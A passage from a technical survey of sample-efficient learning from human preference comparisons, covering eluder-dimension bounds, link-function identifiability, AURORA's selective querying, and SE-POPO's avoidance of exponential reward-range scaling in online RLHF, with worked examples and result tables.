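For utilities that are weighted sums of k features, d is roughly k, up to a logarithm. Once the historian has judged drafts that vary in each feature, the value of any other draft follows. For other classes, d can be much larger. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes functions that jump from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold. Suppose a draft is good if it has enough footnotes, but nobody knows how many are enough. If the system writes drafts with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 footnotes, any of them could be the first good one, so the interface may have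 to ask about all 1,000. A binary search would need about ten questions if the answers were exact.

The most important result for modern systems is Li and colleagues' proof that the eluder dimension of a class of single ReLU units can be exponential in the number of inputs. A ReLU, a common unit in neural networks, returns max(z, 0). It is flat wherever z is negative, so a draft on which it returns zero reveals little about drafts on which it doesn't. The bound on questions for a neural reward model may therefore be larger than the number of drafts, in which case it guarantees nothing. The true number of questions could still be small, because the eluder dimension describes the worst possible order of drafts.

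### Few questions, each repeated many times

For a tabular problem with S states and A actions, Wang and colleagues combine the interface with an existing algorithm and let the person compare single steps. They get bounds on the order of

H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons.

Suppose there are 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, with α = 0.2 and ε = 1, a tenth of the highest possible total reward. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give 50,000 episodes and 6.25 million comparisons. With exact answers, Regan and Boutilier's system needed fewer than 100 questions for the same number of unknown rewards. The interface asks no more than about 50 different questions here, but it repeats each one about 125,000 times.

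Estimating each reward separately is cruder but needs fewer comparisons on this problem. Estimating one reward to within ε/H takes on the order of H²/(α²ε²) comparisons, which is 2,500, so all 50 take 125,000, a fiftieth of the interface's bound. The width test is useful when outputs share features, but in a table of unrelated rewards, an answer about one entry reveals nothing about the others, so the confidence set requires extra precision without any benefit.

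The three-candidate example shows the same waste. With d = 2 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 175,000 comparisons for each of the two drafts, when only about a thousand per draft would be enough to tell the three candidates apart.

Wang and colleagues attribute the large number of queries to treating the learning algorithm as a black box. With OMLE, a general-purpose algorithm, the interface's query bound grows roughly as d³. They therefore built a variant, P-OMLE, that learns from comparisons directly. In each round, it considers every combination of utility function and environment that is still plausible and follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. It compares one draft from that policy with the reference, once, and keeps the utility functions under which the answers so far are reasonably likely. Because all the answers contribute to a single fit,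 no draft has to be compared thousands of times.

This reduces the dependence on d from cubic to linear. P-OMLE also has a regret bound, which the interface lacks. For many kinds of environment, the regret grows as √T, and the part due to learning utilities is proportional to √d/α. But P-OMLE has no width test and queries the historian in every round, so the number of queries also depends on how hard the environment is to learn, even if the historian's preferences are simple.

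### Asking whether an action is good

The number of comparisons in all these bounds grows as 1/ε². Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, remove ε from the count by instead asking the human whether one action in one situation is good or bad. The answer is noisy, but the true reward is 1 if the human would say "good" more than half the time and 0 otherwise.

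The system first explores without any rewards and stores the situations and actions it meets. It then selects which of them to ask about, each time picking the one with the widest disagreement between reward functions that nearly agree on everything already chosen. This calculation doesn't use the human's answers, so the system can prepare all its questions in advance and send them in one batch. The preference-to-reward interface, by contrast, has to wait for each batch of answers before running the next width test.

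Kong and Yang assume that the probability of a human answering "good" is always more than Δ away from one half. Their method needs on the order of H·dim²/Δ² answers, where dim is the larger of the eluder dimension and a related measure of the size of the function class. This number doesn't depend on the target accuracy ε or the complexity of the environment, because once an estimate is clearly on the right side of one half, it rounds to exactly the right reward and more answers can't improve it. Greater accuracy requires only more exploration, which the system can reuse for other tasks in the same environment.

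In their simulations, choosing questions this way took about 70 answers to get within 0.02 of the best policy, while passive learning took about 200. With a fixed number of answers, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as Δ rose from 0.02 to 0.1.

This assumes that no case is borderline. A human who is right at least 80% of the time has Δ = 0.3, and 1/Δ² is about 11. But if the historian calls some paragraph good 51% of the time, Δ is 0.01 and 1/Δ² is 10,000. "Good" is also an absolute standard, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

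### Why the link function must be known and steep

The interface can't turn win rates into utilities without knowing F. In the example behind Wang and colleagues' impossibility result, a person prefers chapter 1 to chapter 2 in 70% of comparisons, chapter 2 to chapter 3 in 80%, and chapter 1 to chapter 3 in 90.3%. Two different link functions fit these numbers:

| | Utility of chapter 1 | Chapter 2 | Chapter 3 |
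|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 |
| A curve with a kink at 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

Now suppose the system must choose between writing chapter 2 for certain and a gamble that yields chapter 1 with probability 0.61 and chapter 3 otherwise. Under the logistic curve the gamble is worth about −0.024, so chapter 2 is better. Under the other curve it is worth 0.005, so the gamble is better. (The printed proof swaps the two probabilities, which would make chapter 2 better under both curves.) More comparisons wouldn't show which option is better, because both curves predict the same percentages.

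The stakes in that example are tiny, but they could be larger. If chapter 1 has utility 1, chapter 3 has utility 0, and F can be any increasing curve, the same percentages are consistent with chapter 2 having any utility between 0.5 and 1.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids the problem by never estimating utilities. Its algorithm changes the policy slightly at random, has someone compare outputs from the old and new versions, and moves in the direction of whichever wins the majority. In theory the person compares whole batches, so a batch of gambles would be compared with a batch of chapter 2s, and the result would directly reflect average quality. The guarantee is weaker than Wang and colleagues' because the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would improve much, which may not be the best one, and some error remains unless the batches are large.

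In simulations with two robots, Zhang and Ying compared the method with ZPG, a similar one that assumes a logistic curve. Each batch contained a single trajectory.

| Robot and true link function | ZPG return | Sign-SZPO return |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| HalfCheetah, linear | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper, logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper, linear | 2,831 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better when it assumed the right link function and clearly worse when it assumed the wrong one, though it still learned useful behaviour in the second case.

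The second impossibility result concerns slope. In the extreme case, the historian never errs and so never reveals how far apart two chapters are. A curve that only flattens out causes a milder version of the same problem. If whole trajectories have utilities between 0 and 10, the slope of the logistic curve falls to about 0.000045, and 1/α² is nearly 500 million.

The fixed reference makes this worse, because a random policy usually produces something bad. Suppose two good drafts are 4 and 4.5 units better than τ₀. They beat it in 98.2% and 98.9% of comparisons, and these rates are hard to tell apart. If the drafts were compared directly, the better one would win 62% of the time. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the bound could depend on the slope near the relevant differences rather than on the smallest slope anywhere, but leave this open.

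### Whether repeated answers are independent

The calculation of m treats the historian's answers to the same question as independent draws. Wang and colleagues doubt a similar assumption in their extension of the interface to people who rank K outputs at once. The extension uses the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry to rankings. Under that model, someone who ranks K/2 copies of one draft and K/2 copies of another provides K/2 independent comparisons, which cuts the number of queries by a factor of up to K. Wang and colleagues think a person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently, and suspect the saving is an artefact of the model. The same objection applies to asking one historian the same question m times.

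In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of AI responses after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. Independent answers that favour one response 80% of the time would agree in 68% of comparisons, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same rate would result if people had a fixed opinion about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. When someone has a fixed opinion about a pair, all m answers would be the same, and the interface would infer the largest possible difference in utility from what might be a mild preference.

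Having the same person rate a text twice is a sharper test of whether ratings are independent draws around a shared true value. If they were, a person's second rating would resemble their own first rating no more than it resembled anyone else's. In the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators' repeat scores for 250 texts correlated with their own earlier scores at 0.58 and 0.42, while first-round correlations between different annotators ranged from −0.24 to 0.15. Those texts seem to include many picked for strong initial disagreement, which would exaggerate the contrast. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues report a much less consistent annotator, who rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They argue that some such answers reflect no preference at all, in which case averaging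 them can't recover one.

Even a weak correlation between answers greatly limits how much extra answers help. If any two answers to a question have correlation ρ, then m of them are worth m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers. With ρ = 0.1, they are never worth more than 10 independent answers, however large m is.

Asking m different historians would make the answers more independent, but the historians may not share one utility function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that unless F is a straight line, win rates in a mixed population don't determine average utility. Suppose 80% of historians prefer draft A by 0.5 and 20% prefer draft B by 3. Under the logistic curve, A wins 50.7% of comparisons, although B is better by 0.2 on average. The interface would rank A above B, and asking more historians would only increase the statistical confidence in that ranking.

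### When preferences run in circles

A mixed group can also have preferences that fit no utility function. Suppose 40% of historians rank three drafts A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Each historian is consistent, but A beats B with 65% of the votes, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%, so no draft beats both of the others.

A utility model fitted to these votes cannot reproduce the cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the fitted rewards then depend on which pairs are in the data. For example, A gets the highest reward if the data contain only A against B and B against C, but B gets the highest reward if they contain only B against C and C against A.

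Wang and colleagues replace the best policy with the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. Such a policy always exists. In the example, it picks A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3. Against A, its average gain from picking C equals its average loss from picking B, and it breaks even against B and C in the same way. If the utility model holds and the environment isn't random, the von Neumann winner is the best policy.

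Wang and colleagues find it by running two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. Each copy produces an output, a person picks the better one, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser 0. When the comparison depends only on the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, a tabular problem takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes with one comparison in each, where ε is measured in win probability. This bound doesn't depend on the slope α, because the method doesn't need to convert votes into utilities, but the method also has no width test.

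The same idea has since become a method for training language models, called Nash learning from human feedback. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that one algorithm for it converges quickly to an exact solution if at least one solution gives every option a positive probability.

A policy that wins votes may still not have the highest average utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* measures this gap by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the chosen policy's. If people's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their choices follow a logistic curve with a large steepness η, this ratio is about η/2 for the von Neumann winner, and no rule based on one comparison per person can guarantee better. For standard reward learning, the ratio is at least about η.

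## Acting well while asking rarely: contextual bandits with preference queries

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents AURORA, an algorithm for one-step choices that can skip questions and still has a regret bound. None of Wang and colleagues' methods does both. AURORA must choose well in every round but may skip the question once earlier answers settle which option is best. Its guarantees cover noisy comparisons and interval-based querying together, at a single level of evaluation.

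### Regret on both options

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a list of options and learns about an option only by trying it. In a dueling bandit, it chooses two options at a time and sees only which one wins. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner also receives information before each choice, called the context, that can affect which option is best. For a system writing a history essay, the options could be writing styles and the context could be the subject of the next paragraph, since narrative might suit a battle and analysis might suit a treaty.

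In round t, the context xₜ arrives and the system picks two options, aₜ and bₜ, which may be the same. It also decides whether to ask the historian, who prefers aₜ with probability F(f*(xₜ, aₜ, bₜ)), where f* is the true strength of preference, between −1 and 1. In the utility model, f* is the difference in utility between the two options. Sekhari and colleagues make the weaker assumption that swapping the options reverses the sign of f* and that preferences contain no cycles. The contexts can arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks to make learning hard.

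Regret counts the shortfall of both options, whether or not the system asks:

R(T) = Σₜ [f*(xₜ, best, aₜ) + f*(xₜ, best, bₜ)].

If styles A and B have utilities 0.8 and 0.6, the regret for a round is 0.2 when the system picks one of each, zero when it picks A twice, and 0.4 when it picks B twice. Comparing a style with itself reveals nothing, so every informative question adds at least Δ to the regret, where Δ is the difference in utility between the best option and the next best. This measure suits a system that shows readers both versions, and regret would be lower if they saw only the winner.

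### When the system asks

Suppose there are K options. In each round, AURORA works as follows:

1. An online regression algorithm, which updates its estimate after every answer, predicts the strength of preference between any two options. Its total prediction loss may exceed that of the best function in the class by at most Υ, which typically grows only logarithmically with T.
2. The system keeps every function f that has stayed close to these predictions. For each past question s, it takes the squared difference between f and the prediction fₛ made at the time, and it keeps f if these add up to at most β.
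3. Each remaining function ranks some option best in the current context. Those options are the candidates.
4. If there is only one candidate, the system picks it twice and doesn't ask. If there are several, it draws two options and asks the historian to compare them.

As in P-OMLE, all the answers contribute to a single fit, so the system asks about each pair it draws only once.

In every round with a question, the system also computes the width wₜ, the largest disagreement between two remaining functions about the preference between two candidates. The width is at least as large as any candidate's true shortfall. For example, if a candidate falls short of the truly best option by 0.3, some remaining function ranks it at least level with that option, so that function and the truth differ by at least 0.3 on this pair.

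The sum of past widths is therefore a cautious running estimate of regret. While it is below √(KT/β), the system draws both options uniformly from the candidates, which is a good way to learn. Once the sum reaches that limit, the system favours options with higher predicted utility. In the utility model, an option with a predicted shortfall of s gets probability 1/(K + γs), where γ = √(KT/β), and the predicted best option gets the rest. With two options, γ = 100 and s = 0.2, the weaker option has a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%. Reaching the limit changes only which pair the historian sees, because the system still asks whenever more than one candidate remains.

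### Two styles, followed to the last question

With two styles and a single context, the only unknown is the utility of A minus the utility of B. Both styles are candidates as long as the interval for this difference contains zero.

Take the utilities 0.8 and 0.6 again, an essay of 10,000 paragraphs, and a straight-line link function, F(d) = (1 + d)/2, so that A wins 60% of comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, with a 5% chance of failure spread over all the rounds, gives an interval of ±√(25.8/n) after n comparisons of A with B. The answers might go like this:

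| Comparisons of A with B | Wins for A | Estimated difference | Interval | Ask again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 0.14 | −0.368 to 0.648 | Yes |
| 400 | 244 | 0.22 | −0.034 to 0.474 | Yes |
| 650 | 390 | 0.20 | 0.001 to 0.399 | No |

After 650 comparisons, the data show that A is better, and the system writes the rest of the essay in style A. The margin could still be 0.01 or 0.39, but the choice of style doesn't depend on its size.

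Suppose for simplicity that the system draws uniformly until it stops. AURORA draws the two options independently, so half of its questions compare a style with itself. It therefore asks about 1,300 questions, with an average regret of 0.2 each, and its total regret is about 260. (The actual rule would soon start to favour A. Each round would then cost less, but more of the questions would compare A with itself. A practical version could skip those.)

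The same calculation for other gaps shows how regret and questions depend on Δ:

| Gap | Questions | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1,300 | 260 |
| 0.07 | 10,000 | 700 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 200 |

For large gaps, the number of questions grows as 1/Δ² and regret as 1/Δ. For small gaps, the system never stops asking, but each mistake adds little regret. Regret peaks at about 720, at an intermediate gap where the system would need all 10,000 rounds to determine which option is better. That peak grows as √T.

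### The bounds, and why the gap need not be known

Sekhari and colleagues prove bounds of the same shape for any number of options and contexts. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring logarithms, regret is at most on the order of

min{ √(KTβ), K²β²d/Δ },

and the number of questions is at most on the order of

min{ T, K³β³d²/Δ² }.

Here d is the eluder dimension of the class of preference functions at scale Δ, and the best option must lead by at least Δ in every context. The √T regret bound holds no matter how small the gap is.

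A clear gap ends the questions for the following reasons:

1. If two options are candidates, some remaining function ranks a rival at least level with the truly best option. The truth puts the best option ahead by at least Δ. The two functions therefore disagree by at least Δ, so the width is at least Δ whenever the system asks.
2. The remaining functions can disagree by more than ε about the pair that the historian sees in at most (4β/ε² + 1)d questions, where d is now the eluder dimension at scale ε. This is the same kind of argument that limits the interface's questions.
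3. The width refers to the pair with the most disagreement, while the historian sees a random pair. Uniform draws pick the widest pair at least once in K² questions on average, so the limit grows by a factor of K².

These steps give a bound of about K²βd/Δ² questions, which is linear in d. The published bound has d² because the third step fails once the system stops drawing uniformly. In that case the proof counts every round as a question, so the count is at most T, and the switch can happen only if T is at most on the order of K³β³d²/Δ². Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on d can be improved.

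The gap Δ appears only in the proof. AURORA checks only whether more than one candidate remains, so it doesn't need Δ as an input. Wang and colleagues' interface needs a tolerance set in advance and can make the opposite decision. If the interval for a utility difference runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the interface would query under a tolerance of 0.2, but AURORA wouldn't, because the better option is already clear. If the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.01, AURORA queries and the interface doesn't, even though the wrong choice would lose at most 0.01 in utility per option.

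The bounds describe how regret and questions grow, but they are far too loose to predict either for a realistic essay. The confidence limit is

β = 4Υ/α + (16 + 24α)/α² × ln(4 ln(T)/δ).

In the two-style example, α is ½ and β is at least 740. With β at 740, ruling out a difference of zero takes about 18,500 comparisons of A with B, so the system would ask for a comparison on every one of the 10,000 paragraphs. The proof bounds regret by 68√(KTβ) ln(4/δ), which exceeds the greatest possible regret, 2T, until T reaches about 36 million. A flatter link function makes the bounds worse. β grows as 1/α², so the query bound grows as 1/α⁶, a factor of about 17,000 for the logistic curve on this range. Sekhari and colleagues report no experiments and leave practical versions to future work.

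### How few questions could be enough

Every algorithm incurs regret of at least the order of √(KT) on some problem. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm's regret eventually grows more slowly than every power of T, then there is some problem with gap Δ on which, once T is large enough, it must ask at least on the order of K/Δ² questions and incur regret of at least K/Δ.

The proof starts with an ordinary bandit problem, in which each option yields a reward of 0 or 1 and the learner can use a query to see it. Any algorithm for comparisons can also solve this problem. To produce each comparison, the learner tries the two options in turn and declares the one with the higher reward the winner, tossing a coin for ties. A lower bound for ordinary bandits therefore applies to comparisons too.

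If an option trails the best by Δ, raising its average reward by 2Δ creates a second problem in which it leads by Δ. An algorithm with low regret on both problems must mostly avoid this option in the first and mostly choose it in the second. It can tell the problems apart only from answers about this option, and each answer provides information on the order of Δ², so it needs about 1/Δ² answers. The same holds for each of the K − 1 weaker options, and each such answer adds Δ to the regret.

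AURORA's bounds match these lower bounds in Δ and T, up to logarithms, but not in the number of options, K. The query bound grows as K³ and the lower bound as K, which is a factor of 100 with ten options. The lower bound also contains neither d nor β. Sekhari and colleagues think some extra dependence on K is reasonable, since K options make K² possible pairs, but they don't know whether it is necessary.

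### Close calls

Ten thousand paragraphs will include some for which two styles are almost equally good, so a gap that holds in every context is unlikely. To avoid assuming one, let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the best option leads by ε or less. Replacing Δ with ε then adds T_ε β to the gap-dependent regret bound and T_ε² β/K to the query bound. Both bounds hold for every ε at once, because the algorithm doesn't use ε.

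Because the query bound squares the number of close calls, even a small share of them can make it uninformative. Even if β/K were only 1, a hundred close calls among 10,000 paragraphs would add 10,000 questions to the bound, or one for every paragraph. The square again comes from the step that counts every round as a question, so the true number may be much smaller. But AURORA does keep asking about near-ties, where the answer matters least.

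*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) avoids this problem by allowing the learner to abstain. It treats active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled, as regret minimisation with selective queries. In each round the learner predicts one of two labels or abstains, incurs a loss that it may never observe, and decides whether to request the true label. At the end, it returns the decision rule from a randomly chosen round. If the examples are drawn independently from one population, that rule's expected excess error is the average regret, R(T)/T. Low regret with few queries therefore yields an accurate classifier from few labels. Zhu's dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023, updated 2025), includes the same treatment.

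A wrong prediction costs 1, and abstaining costs ½ − γ, slightly less than the average cost of a random guess. The learner keeps an interval for the probability that the label is positive. For γ = 0.1, it acts as follows:

| Interval for the probability | Action |
|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.90 | Predict "positive" without asking |
| 0.46 to 0.57 | Abstain without asking |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | Ask |

The learner asks only if the interval contains ½ and extends beyond the band from ½ − γ to ½ + γ. An interval that contains ½ and is at most γ wide always fits inside the band, so the learner never asks when the interval is that narrow. The number of labels grows as 1/γ², and only logarithmically as the target error shrinks, even if many examples are close calls. The designer chooses γ, which replaces the unknown gap that determines this number in AURORA.

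Zhu and Nowak's learner requests direct labels, so their theorem doesn't apply to comparisons between several options. When there are only two styles, though, "A wins" is itself a label, and abstaining would mean accepting either style or leaving the choice to the historian.

Their regret bound for selective queries includes a measure of the function class's complexity, similar to the eluder dimension. The AURORA team's companion paper, *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), shows that with direct labels, such measures need to appear only in the bound on the number of queries. A class that scores high on such a measure then takes more of the human's time but needn't make the system's choices worse. AURORA's √(KTβ) regret bound also omits such measures.

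### Outperforming the expert who answers

Imitation learning trains a system on guidance from an expert who can already do the task. Sekhari and colleagues extend AURORA to tasks with H steps by running one copy of it for each step. At each step, the system chooses two actions, may query the expert about which is better, and carries out one of the two at random. The expert's answer is again noisy, and it depends on how well the task would go if the expert took over after each action.

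Regret now measures how far the system falls short of the expert's own performance. It is at most

H × (the one-step regret bound) − Adv,

where Adv adds up, over all the situations the system meets, how much better the best action is than the expert's usual choice. Suppose a historian always opens chapters with a list of dates, but recognises that an anecdote would lead to a better chapter. The system can learn to open with anecdotes, even though the historian never does.

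For example, suppose a task has ten steps and the expert's usual action is 0.02 worse than the best one at each step, so Adv is 0.2 per attempt. If the loss from learning were H√T, the system would break even with the expert after 2,500 attempts. After 10,000 it would be ahead by 1,000, because Adv grows in proportion to T and the loss from learning grows only as √T.

DAgger, a standard method that learns from the expert's chosen actions, has no such guarantee. Some earlier methods can also outperform the expert, but they need both the expert's actions and the rewards. Comparisons are enough here because they identify the best action, even though they don't reveal its value.

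The improvement is limited because the expert judges each action by what would follow if the expert took over. An opening may therefore lose the comparison if it works well only when the rest of the chapter is written in a way the historian would never attempt. The theorem also assumes that the historian can foresee, on average, how each opening would affect the finished chapter. The expert judges every pair of actions directly, so this is still one level of evaluation.

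### Correcting an answer after buying it

An expert who is wrong in a predictable way can still be worth asking. Suppose a quantity is either 0.3 or −0.3, with equal probability, and the system guesses 0 without asking. The guess has a squared error of 0.09, and so does the answer of an expert who is always 0.3 too high. Asking still helps, because a system that subtracts 0.3 from the expert's answer gets the quantity exactly right.

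Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study a system that learns such corrections while deciding which answers to buy. In each round it either uses its own free prediction or pays one of several experts for an answer. If it pays, it must decide what correction to make for each possible answer before seeing the actual one. The true outcome becomes known at the end of every round, whether or not the system bought an answer.

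An expert's early answers look bad while the correction is still poor. A system that judges experts by those early losses may stop buying from a useful expert, and then it gets no more answers to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total error from unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of purchases. Their algorithm allows for this error when estimating how good each expert could become, gives less weight to its most uncertain observations, and favours experts who might still be worth the fee.

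Regret is measured against an ideal system that knows the best correction and the best expert in each round, and it includes the fees. Over T rounds with N purchases, and ignoring logarithms, the bound has the form

c₁√T + c₂√N + c₃.

The √N part comes from estimating how useful the experts' corrected answers are, and the √T part comes from estimating, in every round, how accurate the system's free prediction will be. Buying fewer answers shrinks only the √N part, so the regret bound still grows as √T overall. With 10,000 rounds and 100 purchases, for example, √N is 10 and √T is 100.

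The theorem assumes numerical answers and simple models of both the corrections and the risks. The hardest assumption for an overseer to meet is that the true answer becomes known after every round. This holds in weather forecasting, where tomorrow's temperature can be measured, but a historian comparing two chapters never sees their true utilities, so the system would have no data for learning a correction.

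Montreuil and colleagues tested the algorithm on one synthetic and three temperature datasets, with machine-learning models and simulated sensors as the experts. It had a lower average cost, including fees, than seven methods that used purchased answers unchanged. On weather data from Jena, Germany, its cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best alternative. But at the standard fees, it bought an answer in every scored round on two of the datasets, so those results show the benefit of correcting answers, not of asking rarely.

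In a separate test at Jena, raising the query fee fifty-fold cut the share of rounds with a query from 96% to 0.1%, and the algorithm's lead over the best alternative from 0.31 to 0.008. When Montreuil and colleagues gave simpler query rules the same correction method, one of them did equally well on three of the four datasets. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from learning to correct the answers, and little from the more careful query rule.

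## How near-certain preferences inflate regret bounds: online learning from human feedback

Many regret bounds get worse when preferences can be near-certain, and some grow exponentially with the range of possible utilities. This happens even though near-certain preferences should be easy to learn from. For example, almost everyone prefers a right answer to a maths question over a wrong one.

The problem arises in online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model keeps writing new responses during training, people compare them, and the model learns from those comparisons. The main proposed solutions collect a comparison in every round, so their theorems cover noisy comparisons at a single level of evaluation but not width-based querying.

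### Why an easy comparison reveals so little

The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives its slope at a utility difference of x as 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ). If utilities can differ by up to R, the smallest slope, α, occurs at x = R and shrinks roughly as e⁻ᴿ.

| Utility range R | Smallest slope α | 1/α | Win rate of the best output against the worst | Win rate of an output 1 unit below the best |
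|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 73.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.00665 | 150 | 99.33% | 98.20% |
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 22,000 | 99.9955% | 99.9877% |

In the last row, a one-unit change in utility shifts the win rate by less than one answer in 10,000, so a few misclicks would hide the effect.

The preference-to-reward interface had the same problem because people compared each output only with a fixed reference. If the reference is bad, two good outputs are hard to tell apart. When the good outputs are 10 and 8 units better than the reference, telling them apart takes thousands of answers, while a majority vote of five direct comparisons would pick the better one with almost 99% probability.

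The exponential factor comes from a step in the proofs that turns errors in win probability into errors in utility by dividing them by the smallest slope of the curve relating utility to win probability. When R is 10, this multiplies the bound by 22,000.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced the XPO method, left open whether any algorithm could avoid this exponential factor. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) answer that one can. They argue that the factor reflects a real weakness in earlier algorithms, many of which compare new responses with those of a fixed, much weaker model.

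### An opponent that improves

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, learns to beat an opponent and then makes the result its next opponent. The first opponent is the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this training. Each stage works as follows:

1. The system takes a prompt and draws one response from its current policy and one from the opponent.
2. A person picks the better response.
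3. The system refits its policy to the stage's answers, with a bonus for utility functions under which the policy would often beat the opponent. This leads it to try responses that might win more often.
4. After T rounds, the system picks one of the stage's policies at random each time it needs a response. This mixture becomes the next opponent.

The number of stages is R, rounded up. Earlier methods gave a bonus for high possible utility, whereas SE-POPO gives one for a high possible win rate. A response that might be 20 units better than the opponent therefore gets a bonus hardly larger than one that might be 10 units better.

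Suppose the best response is 10 units better than the first opponent's. In the first stage, the system only needs a policy that beats this opponent, say, 90% of the time, and rough estimates of win rates are enough to find one. If that policy's responses are all equally good, they are about 2.2 units better than the opponent's. Four such stages bring the opponent to within 1.2 units of the best response, which now wins only 77% of comparisons, and the curve is steep enough there for answers to be informative again.

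Chen and colleagues make this precise with a lemma. If a response y is at most 1 unit better than the opponent's response y′, then

u(best) − u(y) ≤ 20R × [P(best beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

With R = 10, a win probability shortfall of 0.001 means a utility shortfall of at most 0.2. Dividing by the smallest slope instead would give a limit of 22, more than the whole range.

SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of

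d R⁷ log(N/δ) / ε²

samples, where N is the number of candidate utility functions. The main theorem assumes that each win probability is a weighted sum of d features, which fits awkwardly with a logistic curve, although Chen and colleagues extend it to more general classes.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. When R is 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while eᴿ is only about 22,000. Ignoring all other factors, R⁷ is smaller than eᴿ only once R exceeds about 21.5. If the older bounds grow as e²ᴿ, the threshold is about 6.6.

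Within a stage, the theorem bounds regret in win probability against the current opponent, and this bound grows as √T. On the logistic curve, this regret is at most a quarter of the regret in utility and can be far smaller. Measuring regret in win probability doesn't by itself remove the exponential factor. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bound the same kind of regret for a method that favours poorly explored responses. Their bound still grows exponentially with the utility range, because they divide by the smallest slope to calculate how uncertain each utility difference is.

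### Small gains in the experiments

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-SFT, a language model with 8 billion parameters, for three rounds, using feedback from a reward model instead of people. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and has no exploration bonus.

| Test after three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
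|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts, same judge as in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, same judge as in training | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, different judge | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |

SE-POPO did best on all three, but the first two differences are small. Zhang, Tang and colleagues report nearly the same averages, with error bars of about half a percentage point or more, and the error bars overlap on held-out prompts. The clearest gain is on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark with a different judge. Chen and colleagues think such benchmarks offer little insight into how well a method works in practice, because the people who judge a real system would have the same preferences in training and in use.

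SE-POPO's responses were also about 4% longer than DPO's. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues dropped the part of the bonus that requires new samples from the policy. The remaining part lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, and they suspect this encourages longer responses.

A separate test gives better support for the idea behind the algorithm. Chen and colleagues trained iterative DPO in two ways, comparing the latest model's responses either with each other or with the initial model's. After three rounds, the two versions had similar win rates against the initial model (91.2% and 89.4%) but very different average rewards (−0.02 and −2.63). (The printed table swaps the two rewards, but the text and main results show the correct order.) Both versions learned to beat the initial model, but only the first kept improving much after that.

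SE-POPO's better theoretical dependence on R gave no visible advantage on medium-difficulty programming problems, though it might have been expected to help because one program is often clearly better than another. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let test results decide each comparison, SE-POPO's learning method solved 15.0% of these problems, compared with 15.2% for XPO and 14.5% for DPO.

### Penalising distance from the reference model

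Developers usually don't train a language model to maximise utility alone. They also penalise it for moving too far from the reference model. The usual objective is

J(π) = average utility of π − λ KL(π‖π_ref),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. The policy that maximises J chooses each response with probability proportional to

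π_ref(y) e^(u(y)/λ).

Suppose two writing styles have utilities 0.8 and 0.6, and a reference model uses each half the time. The best policy under the penalty uses the better style 88% of the time when λ = 0.1, but only 55% of the time when λ = 1.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, measure regret on this penalised objective and prove that two existing methods for choosing pairs can fail for an exponentially long time.

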